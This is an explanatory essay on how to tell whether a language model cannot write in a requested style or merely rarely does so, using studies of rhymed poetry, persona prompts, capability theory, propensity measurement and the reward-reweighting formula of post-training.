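# Inability and disinclination in language models: what persona and role prompts can show

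## Default style and requested style

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing whatever text it receives. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and they have recognisable habits when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular style, such as writing flat, polite prose or poems in rhyming four-line stanzas. A user can ask for another style by describing it, supplying samples, or giving the model a character to play. The model sometimes adopts the requested style and sometimes reverts to its usual one.

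When a model is asked for a particular style and answers in its default style, it may be unable to write in the requested one. Or it may be able to, but its training has made that style so rare that the request wasn't enough to produce it. The output looks the same in both cases. Researchers often try to tell them apart by giving the model a persona or a role and checking whether the requested style appears. An early experiment with poetry shows why such a test is useful.

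### Seventeen poems by Whitman

The American poet Walt Whitman wrote without rhyme or four-line stanzas. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI's models could imitate him from a prompt alone. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5-turbo (the model then behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4 to write a poem in Whitman's style for each of 300 short summaries of poems by William Ernest Henley and Christina Rossetti. Most of the resulting poems rhymed and used four-line stanzas. Pointing this out to the chat models and asking for something different mostly produced more rhymed four-line stanzas.

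GPT-4 then received the longest prompt it could take. The prompt contained 17 Whitman poems, each with its summary, followed by a new summary with the poem left blank. About a quarter of the results dropped the rhymed structure and looked like Whitman on the surface.

Sawicki and colleagues gave the long prompt, with its 17 unrhymed poems, to GPT-4, not ChatGPT. It would also be wrong to say that the model "kept rhyming", because the result concerns a quarter of 300 poems, or about 75. They call this part of their work preliminary.

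GPT-4 had evidently learned a fair amount of Whitman, so ignorance of his work does not explain the result. When the same researchers asked it for the text of ten Whitman poems by title, it returned five almost word for word, including two that were also in the long prompt. Reciting poems is a different task from composing them, however.

For the study's headline numbers, Sawicki and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the generated poems from real Whitman, so 50% accuracy would mean a perfect imitation. The classifiers scored 100% against all three models with the short prompt and 99.5% against GPT-4 with the long one. Accuracy fell to 61.5% against an older GPT-3 model that the group had fine-tuned (trained further) on Whitman's poems. Since the classifiers identified practically every poem from the long prompt, they presumably identified the unrhymed ones too, and must have been using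 something other than rhyme. The 99.5% is therefore evidence about sounding like Whitman, which is much harder than not rhyming. The 75 or so poems are better evidence about rhyme, and they show that GPT-4 could avoid it at least some of the time.

### What a default is

One needs to know roughly how a model generates text to see how it could be able to do something and still hardly ever do it.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this sampling, the same prompt can give a different poem each time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens.

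A model produces a given style at a certain rate. If it writes an unrhymed poem one time in twenty, someone who asks for ten independently generated poems has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting only rhymed ones, and might well conclude that the model can't write unrhymed poems.

The rates come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. The resulting base model has no single voice. It tends to continue a free-verse poem in free verse and a forum quarrel with more quarrelling. The second stage, post-training, is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, including training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless.

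Post-training gives the model a default character, the assistant, and a small amount of it can be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples, choosing or writing answers that shared the tone of a helpful AI assistant. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which formats to use with users. If that is right, a post-trained model should still be able to write unrhymed verse. Their experiment does not settle this, because they measured how good the assistant's answers were and did not test whether it could still write in the styles it had stopped using.

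The narrowing also occurs outside literature. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that aligned models tend to give 7 when asked for a random number. This tendency doesn't mean that the models are unable to produce other numbers.

Default behaviour is what a model does under a neutral prompt, which states the task but nothing about style or speaker. Prompts can change this default behaviour in several ways. A system prompt is text that the operator of an application places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A persona prompt describes who is speaking ("You are a poet in Brooklyn in 1855 who despises rhyme"), and a role prompt assigns a function or a part to play ("Act as an editor and strike out every rhyme"). Persona and role prompts overlap, and either can go in the system prompt or the user's message. The Whitman prompts differed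 slightly from both, since they named or showed a style without saying who the model was supposed to be.

### Rhyme in later models

The models of early 2023 are long obsolete, so it matters whether the habit outlived them. For a while it clearly did.

Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, collected 5,760 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms and styles. About 90% contained at least one end rhyme, compared with 65% of a set of poems by humans. The models could follow many requests for a particular form. For example, GPT-4's sonnets almost always had 14 lines. But the models sometimes used their default style despite the request. When asked for a limerick, which should have five lines, one model wrote five rhymed quatrains.

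Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, tested this more directly with 15,018 poems from nine models, counting a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed. When the models were given no instructions about rhyme, 95% of their poems rhymed. The rate for human poets was at most 91% in any period Heuser sampled, and 4% for postwar poets. When asked for unrhymed verse, the models still rhymed 53% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between models.

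| Model or family | Poems that rhymed when the prompt called for unrhymed verse |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 88% |
| OLMo2 | 83% |
| Claude | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 | 25% |

These averages combine different kinds of failure. Some prompts explicitly asked for a poem that did not rhyme, while others asked for blank verse, which is unrhymed by definition, or for a poem in the style of Whitman. Every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme its "blank verse", and Heuser suspects that the others were unfamiliar with the form. A model that rhymes because it misunderstands the term may still be able to write unrhymed lines.

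It is less clear how the frontier models of 2026 would do. Users' anecdotes suggest that ChatGPT has improved unevenly since 2024, but published counts of this kind don't seem to cover the newest systems. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), the largest recent collection, Matthews and Hamilton generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models but did not measure whether the poems kept to the requested form.

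### Could not, or seldom did

The best evidence that post-trained models rhyme by default but can still write unrhymed verse comes from Heuser's comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the base model and the post-trained "instruct" model. Heuser gave each the first five lines of historical poems to complete and discarded completions that looked memorised. On postwar poems, the base model rhymed about 10% of the time, not far from the poets' own 4%, while the instruct model rhymed about 60%.

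So the Llama base model had learned to write verse without rhyme, though not necessarily good verse, and the heavy rhyming came with post-training. Post-training did not remove the ability, since Llama 3.1 complied about three times in four when the prompt asked for unrhymed verse. Heuser also checked whether the rhyming came from too much rhymed poetry in the training data, and found that poems in that data did not rhyme noticeably more often than poems absent from it.

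Gemini Pro's result is harder to interpret. Its rate fell only slightly, from above 90% to 88%. Without a base version for comparison, this small change is about as consistent with a very strong default as with a real inability.

Matthews and Hamilton's poems also suggest unused ability. Each of their models rhymed thousands of different words, from 3,794 for the least varied to 6,929 for the most, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. Yet the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all the rhymes, against about 12% in a much smaller set of published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness. A sample of a few dozen poems would miss most of the rarer rhymes and make a model look less capable than it is. The finding is about variety among rhymes, however, and a model that can use many rhymes might still be unable to write without rhyming.

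Inability may also play a part, because a model trained on written tokens is not trained on how words sound. Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *ByGPT5*, asked the newly released ChatGPT for quatrains in set rhyme schemes and found that it tended to put rhymes in arbitrary places, even with examples in the prompt. Models still had trouble with rhyme more than three years later. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) compared language models, including Claude and GPT, with a specialised program at marking the rhymes in poems in seven languages, and none of them matched it in any language. One typical error was to mark a ballad stanza, in which only the second and fourth lines rhyme, as two rhyming couplets.

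A model that cannot reliably tell which words rhyme will have trouble finding stray rhymes in its own work. This explains misplaced rhymes much better than it explains too many rhymes. Most pairs of English words do not rhyme, so a writer who could not recognize rhymes and chose words for their meaning would write mostly unrhymed lines. A model that rhymes too much must therefore have a tendency to rhyme, and in Llama's case, at least, most of that tendency came from post-training.

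### What depends on the answer

If a style is merely rare by default, a more explicit request or more samples may well produce it. If the model cannot write in that style, rewording the prompt won't help, and the user is better off switching models. Sawicki and colleagues tried several ways of structuring their prompts, saw no meaningful difference in quality, and recommended fine-tuning instead.

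A developer faces the same choice, at greater expense. A bad default may need only a line in the system prompt, or a change to the preferences that post-training rewards, for instance if the people rating poems have been marking down those that don't rhyme. A missing ability needs new training data, or perhaps a model with better access to how words sound. Mistaking either problem for the other wastes effort. More free verse in pretraining would probably have done little for Llama 3.1, whose base model could already write it.

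To show that alignment training removed an ability from a model, a researcher needs a base model that had the ability, a post-trained model that has lost it, and some reason to blame alignment training over the rest of post-training. A poem that rhymes when it should not doesn't establish any of these. People also often describe the behavior in words that assume what hasn't been shown. Gwern Branwen's page *Generative AI mode collapse* (mode collapse is the loss of variety in a model's output) lists models "refusing to write non-rhyming poetry" among the effects of post-training, which implies that the models could write it.

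People can also blame the wrong kind of training for repetitive output. The forum essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* described strangely repetitive behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and helped to spread the belief that the cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF, and the essay now includes an apology for the mistake. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found no strong argument that RLHF should reduce variety more than other fine-tuning does. Heuser's Llama comparison cannot settle the question either, because it compares a base model with a finished assistant and so does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training.

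## What counts as inability and what counts as disinclination

Defining what a model can write as whatever it has some chance of writing is too broad, because it implies that every language model can write everything. The last step of the calculation turns a score for each token into a probability, and the usual formula never gives exactly zero. The probability of a whole poem is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it isn't zero either. Under ordinary unrestricted sampling, even a model that has rhymed in every poem anyone has seen from it has some minute chance of writing *Song of Myself*, which doesn't rhyme. Some sampling settings do rule tokens out, for instance by keeping only the 40 most likely at each step.

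In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) drew on older work about human abilities to ask what makes a claim like "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam" true. They imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random from its whole vocabulary, with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce any poem, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 100-token poem is about one in 10^470, and nobody would say that it is able to write poetry. Ability therefore requires some degree of reliability. The degree depends on the task, and for something like hate speech, Harding and Sharadin accept that a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern.

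### Competence and performance

A standard of reliability doesn't specify the conditions under which the model has to be reliable. Linguists have long faced the same problem in studying human speakers. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying capacity, from performance, how the speaker uses that capacity on a particular occasion. A tired or distracted speaker makes mistakes without having forgotten the language.

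*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), applies the distinction to AI. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. Similarly, a base model may fail to answer in the format a test requires, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar gap between the results of asking a model outright whether a sentence is grammatical and the results of comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences. It also warns that, conversely, a model can score highly by using shallow shortcuts even if it lacks the competence.

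A model can perform below its competence without being either unable or disinclined to do the task. For example, a length limit may cut off its poem, or it may miss the instruction that matters in a long prompt.

Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to language models by defining the model strictly as the fixed function that turns tokens into scores. They treat the prompt, the system prompt and the sampling settings as "background conditions", like the lighting in a room where someone is examining a vase. A persona prompt changes only these conditions. Fine-tuning changes the function itself, so by their convention it produces a different model.

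### Success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin argue that it is too broad to count a model as able to do something whenever it does it reliably under at least one set of background conditions, though they think most practitioners use roughly this definition. Given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", a model outputs 57, which is correct, but this doesn't show that it can add. Memorised answers, such as GPT-4's recital of Whitman, raise the same problem.

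Their solution is to add a condition. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions and across a range of test questions, the following reliably holds: whenever the best explanation of an output is that it was directed at the task, the output succeeds. As shorthand they say that the model succeeds when it "tries". The word implies no will or intention, and they offer a behavioural test for it with two parts:

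- The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task.
- The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter.

In an addition problem, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The prompt that dictates 57 fails the test because the model produces 57 whatever the numbers are.

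To evaluate a model, a researcher asks it many questions under several sets of background conditions and discards the outputs that don't count as attempts. If the remaining outputs reliably succeed under any one set of conditions, the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin add that one should be wary if the remaining outputs cover only a narrow range of questions.

On this account, a model can have an ability and hardly ever use it, and RLHF typically has this effect because it makes some kinds of attempt much rarer while mostly not changing the chance of success when the model tries. This is close to disinclination as the term is used here, where a model rarely does something by default but does it reliably when suitably prompted.

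### A style that appears only in character

A model might rhyme whenever a user asks for free verse, but write new, unrhymed poems nine times out of ten when told "You are a poet in Brooklyn in 1855 who despises rhyme". Can this model write unrhymed verse?

Sampled poems vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the behavioural test has to compare how often the style appears instead of requiring identical output. Changing "despises" to "adores" in the prompt should bring the rhymes back, and changing "Brooklyn" to "Boston" should make no difference. If both predictions hold, the poems count as attempts at unrhymed verse, and since nearly all of them succeed, the model has the ability. Its failure under the plain request was then due to background conditions.

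But if the poems stay unrhymed even when the character adores rhyme, imitation of Whitman explains them better than an attempt to avoid rhyme. On a strict reading of the account, the model then doesn't count as able to write unrhymed verse, because it never "tried" to write any. This seems harsh, since it did write unrhymed poems.

Philosophers know the problem from human cases, such as the person who can dance but flails about when she tries to. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, found that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, share some of the older theories' problems. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, on which someone is able to do a thing if trying some other action available to them would typically lead them to do it. For the imaginary model, playing Whitman is that action. The repaired version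 is more useful for separating inability from disinclination, since the question is whether the model can produce such text by any means.

The repair also helps with a hypothetical case that is a problem for the original account. If training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. For a text-only model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by its probability, so a model lacks the ability to do something if that action is practically never available to it.

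Applying the account to style raises another difficulty, which the repair doesn't solve. An answer of 58 is recognisably a failed attempt at 23 + 34, but a rhymed poem might be a failed attempt at unrhymed verse or no attempt at all. If a researcher discards every rhymed poem as a non-attempt, the remaining poems succeed by definition and every model passes. The researcher therefore needs some sign of an attempt other than success, such as whether the request for unrhymed verse changed the model's output. In Heuser's study the request made hardly any difference to Gemini Pro's output, so most of its rhymed poems probably don't qualify as attempts. Those poems are weak evidence that Gemini Pro was unable to avoid rhyme, and the remaining attempts are too few to show that it was able to.

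### Measuring the tendency separately

In 2026 a group of researchers proposed a way to measure tendencies in their own right. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensity" for any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, stylistic preferences included. Their starting point is a standard formula from educational testing for the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

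$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ sets how sharply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts performance, but too much or too little of a propensity can. One of their examples offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The 50% chance pays best on average, at 15 dollars, but a very reckless chooser will go for the 500 and a timid one will take the certain 10.

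Each question therefore gets an ideal band with a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$, and the formula gets two factors, one for each limit:

$P = A\,\sigma(a'(\theta - l))\,\sigma(a'(u - \theta))$

Now $\theta$ is the level of the propensity, and $r = (u-l)/2$ is half the width of the band. The term $a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$ makes the edges of narrow bands steeper, and $A = \sigma(a'r)^{-2}$ makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle. The band for the gambling question runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With $a = 1$, success is certain at −1, about 54% likely at the upper limit and about 4% likely at 3. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no level is too high, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

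To estimate a model's $\theta$, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave it about 250 multiple-choice questions per propensity and found the value that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They kept the questions easy so that lack of skill would seldom decide the result. They ran each model first with no system prompt, to measure its default, and then with seven prompts meant to push it to levels from −3 to +3. They measured steerability as the correlation between the requested and measured levels, where 1 means the two rise perfectly in step.

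A model's default score can be a poor guide to what it will do when prompted. Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking by default (−2.79) but had a steerability of 0.95. The model listed as Nemo was almost neutral on introversion by default (−0.14) and barely moved when prompted (steerability 0.12).

A high correlation doesn't show that a model can reach every level, though. Llama 3.2 also had a correlation of 0.95 for its readiness to make claims about things it doesn't know, yet its measured level stayed below zero even when prompts pushed for a positive one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave open whether it lacked the capability to follow those prompts or resisted them, and their measure doesn't distinguish the two.

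Knowing the propensities helped predict which questions models would get right on benchmarks the predictor had not seen. The gain was only 0.019, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. There was no clear gain on benchmarks the predictor had seen.

The method does not transfer easily to writing. A follow-up by Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extends it to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to hedonism, none of them a writing style. Even for these, a language model that rated the questions without seeing the intended bands matched both limits exactly only 30.5% of the time, though it came within one level on both for 83.2%. More importantly, writing a poem takes skill, whereas a multiple-choice question can be so easy that only the tendency matters. For style, researchers have to infer whether they are seeing tendency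 or skill from how the output changes as they try harder to elicit the style.

### Three rates

Three measurements make that comparison possible:

- The default rate is the share of outputs that show the style under neutral prompts.
- The best prompted rate is the highest share that any prompt in a stated set achieves.
- The tuned rate is the share under the same neutral prompts after a stated, small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the style.

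All three have to concern the same task. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, compares two different tasks. He collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found none in which a miracle, an unexplained coincidence or the like solved the problem. When he asked for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 80% to 87% of trials. He concludes that the models had the capability but did not express it. That is very likely true, but listing examples of divine intervention is a different task from writing a story that depends on one. The obvious comparison was to ask for such a story. Shigemura also classified all 300 texts himself and added the requests for examples after the fact.

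The best rate found across many prompts tends to be too high, because it is the maximum of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model writes unrhymed poems 2% of the time whatever the prompt, and a researcher tries 50 prompts with 20 poems each. There is about a 95% chance that at least one prompt yields two or more unrhymed poems, which would make the best rate appear to be 10% or higher. The researcher can correct for this by running the best prompt again and counting only the new poems.

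In an invented example, three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each write competent unrhymed verse 2% of the time by default. A researcher tries the same 20 prompts on each model, reruns the best prompt, and then fine-tunes a copy of each model on 200 unrhymed poems.

| Invented model | Default rate | Best prompted rate | Tuned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2% | 94% | 97% |
| Birch | 2% | 12% | 91% |
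| Cedar | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The three models have similar default rates but should be classified differently. Ash is plainly disinclined, since a suitable prompt nearly always works. Cedar is unable, as far as these attempts show. Birch is harder to classify, because it is in effect unable for a user who can only write prompts, but a developer can get unrhymed verse from it with a little fine-tuning. Two hundred poems seem too few to teach a model to write verse from nothing, so Birch probably had most of the ability already. Harding and Sharadin accept success after light fine-tuning as indirect evidence that a model already had an ability, and suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. Fine-tuning can also teach new abilities, however, and with enough of it Cedar would presumably learn to write unrhymed verse too.

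Now suppose the researcher adds a twenty-first prompt containing 17 unrhymed poems, checks that the models aren't copying them, and finds that Birch writes unrhymed verse 60% of the time. "Birch can't do this when prompted" is no longer a fair summary, even though Birch hasn't changed. "12% under the best of 20 prompts" is a more useful result than "unable" because it will still be true when somebody finds a better prompt. Whether 60% counts as reliable depends on the use. Someone who generates five drafts will get at least one unrhymed poem about 99% of the time, but an application that shows users the first draft will fail 40% of the time.

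Regulators have also had to consider how much effort goes into testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential misusers could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The code's examples include prompt engineering, tools and fine-tuning. Under that rule, a developer who had tried only the 20 prompts could not report that Birch was unable.

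### Refusal, misunderstanding and lack of skill

A low best prompted rate can have several causes, and only one of them is inability in the ordinary sense.

Refusals are the easiest to spot because the model declines explicitly. It may say that it can't write in the requested style, but that is weak evidence of inability. Researchers should count refusals separately from failures. If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests and succeeds at nine of the other ten, its overall success rate is 9%, but its success rate on the requests it attempts is 90%. The 90% rate is uncertain because it is based on only ten attempts, which may have been the easiest requests.

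A model can also be willing to comply but misunderstand the request, as may have happened with "blank verse" in Heuser's study. One way to test for this is to supply the missing knowledge. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures performance on a task three times: with no help, with the task's prerequisites correctly filled in, and with false ones. For blank verse, the prerequisite is a definition. If a model rhymes when asked for "blank verse" but stops when the prompt adds "unrhymed lines of ten syllables", it had misunderstood the term but could already write unrhymed verse.

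A model probably lacks the skill when it does not refuse, has the definition, and clearly responds to the request but still falls short. For instance, a model asked for a poem without rhymes might drop the four-line stanzas and write longer lines but still include stray rhymes.

The kind of help that works is also evidence of whether a model was unable or disinclined. Harding and Sharadin suggest that sample answers in the prompt help partly by getting a model to attempt the right task, whereas step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it does. By that reasoning, a model that needs only a few sample poems was probably disinclined, and one that needs to draft, check for rhymes and revise is weak at the skill. But sample poems also show a model what blank verse is, so a researcher who wants to tell disinclination from misunderstanding should try giving it a definition first.

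## How post-training makes a style rare

A short formula shows how training on rewards can make a model disinclined to write in a style. The formula describes an ideal that real networks only approximate, so the rest of the evidence here concerns how closely they match it.

### The reweighting formula

In RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number, called its reward. The developer then trains the language model to increase its average reward minus a penalty, which grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their starting values.

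*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without the KL penalty, the optimal model would write the single highest-reward text every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write out the goal of this training for a given prompt. It is to find the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

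$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The solution is

$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \dfrac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$

- $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is one possible answer to it.
- $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that answer before the training, and $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is its probability after ideal training.
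- $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Some papers attach $\beta$ to the penalty instead, so their small $\beta$ is a large one here.)
- $Z(x)$ is the sum of the top line over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Any other choice of $\pi$ scores worse than $\pi^*$ by exactly $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This amount is never negative, so no choice does better.

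$Z(x)$ cancels out when we compare two answers, so training multiplies the odds of one against the other by $e^{\beta \Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards.

### Plain and polished

Suppose a model has only two styles, plain and polished. Before reward training, it answers a neutral prompt in the plain style with probability 0.3 and in the polished style with probability 0.7. The polished style earns 1 more unit of reward, and $\beta$ is 5.

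Training divides the odds of a plain answer by $e^5$, or about 148. The odds fall from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 0.0029, so the model now writes plainly about 0.3% of the time. A sample of 100 answers would have a 75% chance of containing no plain ones.

A persona prompt such as "You are a farmer who hates fancy talk" might raise the probability of the plain style to 0.95 in the starting model. If polished answers still earn 1 unit more reward under this prompt, training lowers the odds of a plain answer from 19 to 0.13, or a probability of about 11%. The plain style is then roughly 40 times as common as under the neutral prompt, but most answers are still polished. A persona would have to raise the probability of the plain style to 99.3% in the starting model for half of the trained model's answers to be plain.

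The reward may instead favour doing what the persona calls for. If plain answers receive 1 unit more reward than polished ones under this prompt, training multiplies the plain style's odds of 19 to 1 by 148, and the plain style then appears more than 99.9% of the time.

| Prompt | Plain before training | Style the reward favours | Plain after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30% | Polished | 0.3% |
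| Persona | 95% | Polished | 11% |
| Persona | 95% | Plain, as the persona requires | Over 99.9% |

The last two rows use the same persona and starting model but differ in what training rewarded. The persona works if training rewarded playing the part, but not if it rewarded polished writing regardless of the persona.

A reward difference of 1 is not extreme. Developers usually fit reward models so that people prefer one answer to another with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the formula for test-takers. A difference of 1 means that people choose the polished answer 73% of the time. Dierking and colleagues warn that training can turn even a slight majority among raters into a strong preference. If 55% of people prefer polish, the difference is only 0.2, but the plain style still falls from 30% to 14% at $\beta = 5$ and to below 1% at $\beta = 20$.

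Training multiplies each answer's probability by a positive number, so any answer that was possible before remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true in the sense that no probability reaches zero, but for most purposes a user will find a style with a probability of 0.3% absent.

Under this formula, if the reward depends only on style, training multiplies the probabilities of all plain answers to a prompt by the same number, so their proportions to one another don't change. The trained model's rare plain answers would then be as good as the starting model's. Ideal reward training would therefore produce only disinclination, with no loss of skill.

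### Why a real network may depart from the formula

The formula assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding polish on ordinary requests may also change how the network responds to persona prompts. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues found in experiments that training models towards one viewpoint made them worse at adopting the opposite one on request.

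The network may also be unable to represent the ideal probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As the penalty for moving away from the starting model gets weaker, the ideal probabilities approach those of the starting model with the invalid answers filtered out, which keeps all the variety among the valid ones. But if no setting of the network's weights gives that result, weakening the penalty makes the share of valid answers matter more relative to closeness to the starting model. Training may then favour a network that repeats a few safe answers over one that is more varied but sometimes wrong. This prediction is qualitative, so it doesn't give the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot.

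Under the formula, answers with equal rewards also keep their original proportions, but in practice they often don't. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work from several fields in which training left a system with only a few of many equally good solutions.

Finally, developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given answer to each prompt. If each prompt has only one target answer, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability 1. This would delete the alternatives, at least for the prompts in the training set. If reward training follows, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ in the formula is the fine-tuned model rather than the base model, and the fine-tuned model's answers may already be much less varied.

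*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the version from each stage of training. Two of its three lines went through the same sequence of methods with different data, and the third went straight to reinforcement learning. Across 13 models and 15 tasks, the same method reduced variety differently depending on the data. The losses were in the weights, not just a side effect of making the model write out its reasoning first. Blaming a model's repetitiveness on RLHF is therefore too simple without knowing what data the developer used.

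*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that post-training made models' text more regular and polished, and traced part of the change to one direction in their activations.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training mainly selects among things a model can already do predates most of this work. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model's capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and its formats from alignment, a view called the superficial alignment hypothesis. They inferred that a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

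Besides the comparison with GPT-4, Zhou and colleagues had suggestive evidence from conversation. Their 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, yet the resulting model could hold a coherent conversation, and it improved a lot after they added 30 sample dialogues. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach conversation from scratch.

The hypothesis is less convincing for skills that have right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples.

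Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics-tuned model got 46.5% of test problems right, and the other got 14.7%. But when GPT-4o judged which model's answers were better, it chose the less accurate model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned model 0.24% of the time. Because a judge can prefer wrong answers in a pleasant style, its preferences don't show whether a model has a capability, and much of the early evidence for the hypothesis came from such preferences. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

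This objection is mostly about capabilities, but their results on format support Zhou and colleagues, since 100 examples were enough. Literary style probably falls between the two. Leaving out rhyme looks like format, but writing lines that could pass for Whitman's looks more like mathematics, a skill that may keep improving with more training.

The disagreement is partly about what the hypothesis means, because "capabilities" and "formats" have no agreed definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with a single measurement, the complexity of a task, defined as the length of the shortest program that performs the task to a given standard. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. One that can call on a pretrained model might need only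 a prompt, a few training examples or a small change to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes the shortest program short for many complex tasks.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits. They tested models on mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of these tasks they found programs of 151 kilobytes or less that made models perform well. With a model that had only been through pretraining, however, getting the best performance could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed to reach this performance, which pretraining had already made possible.

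Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test style, but their measure, the length of the shortest program that produces a behavior, suits it well. A persona prompt is a very short program, perhaps a hundred bytes long, and fine-tuning on 200 poems is a much longer one. Post-training that makes free verse rare would lengthen the shortest program for getting it. No obvious length separates a rare style from one the model cannot produce, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial.

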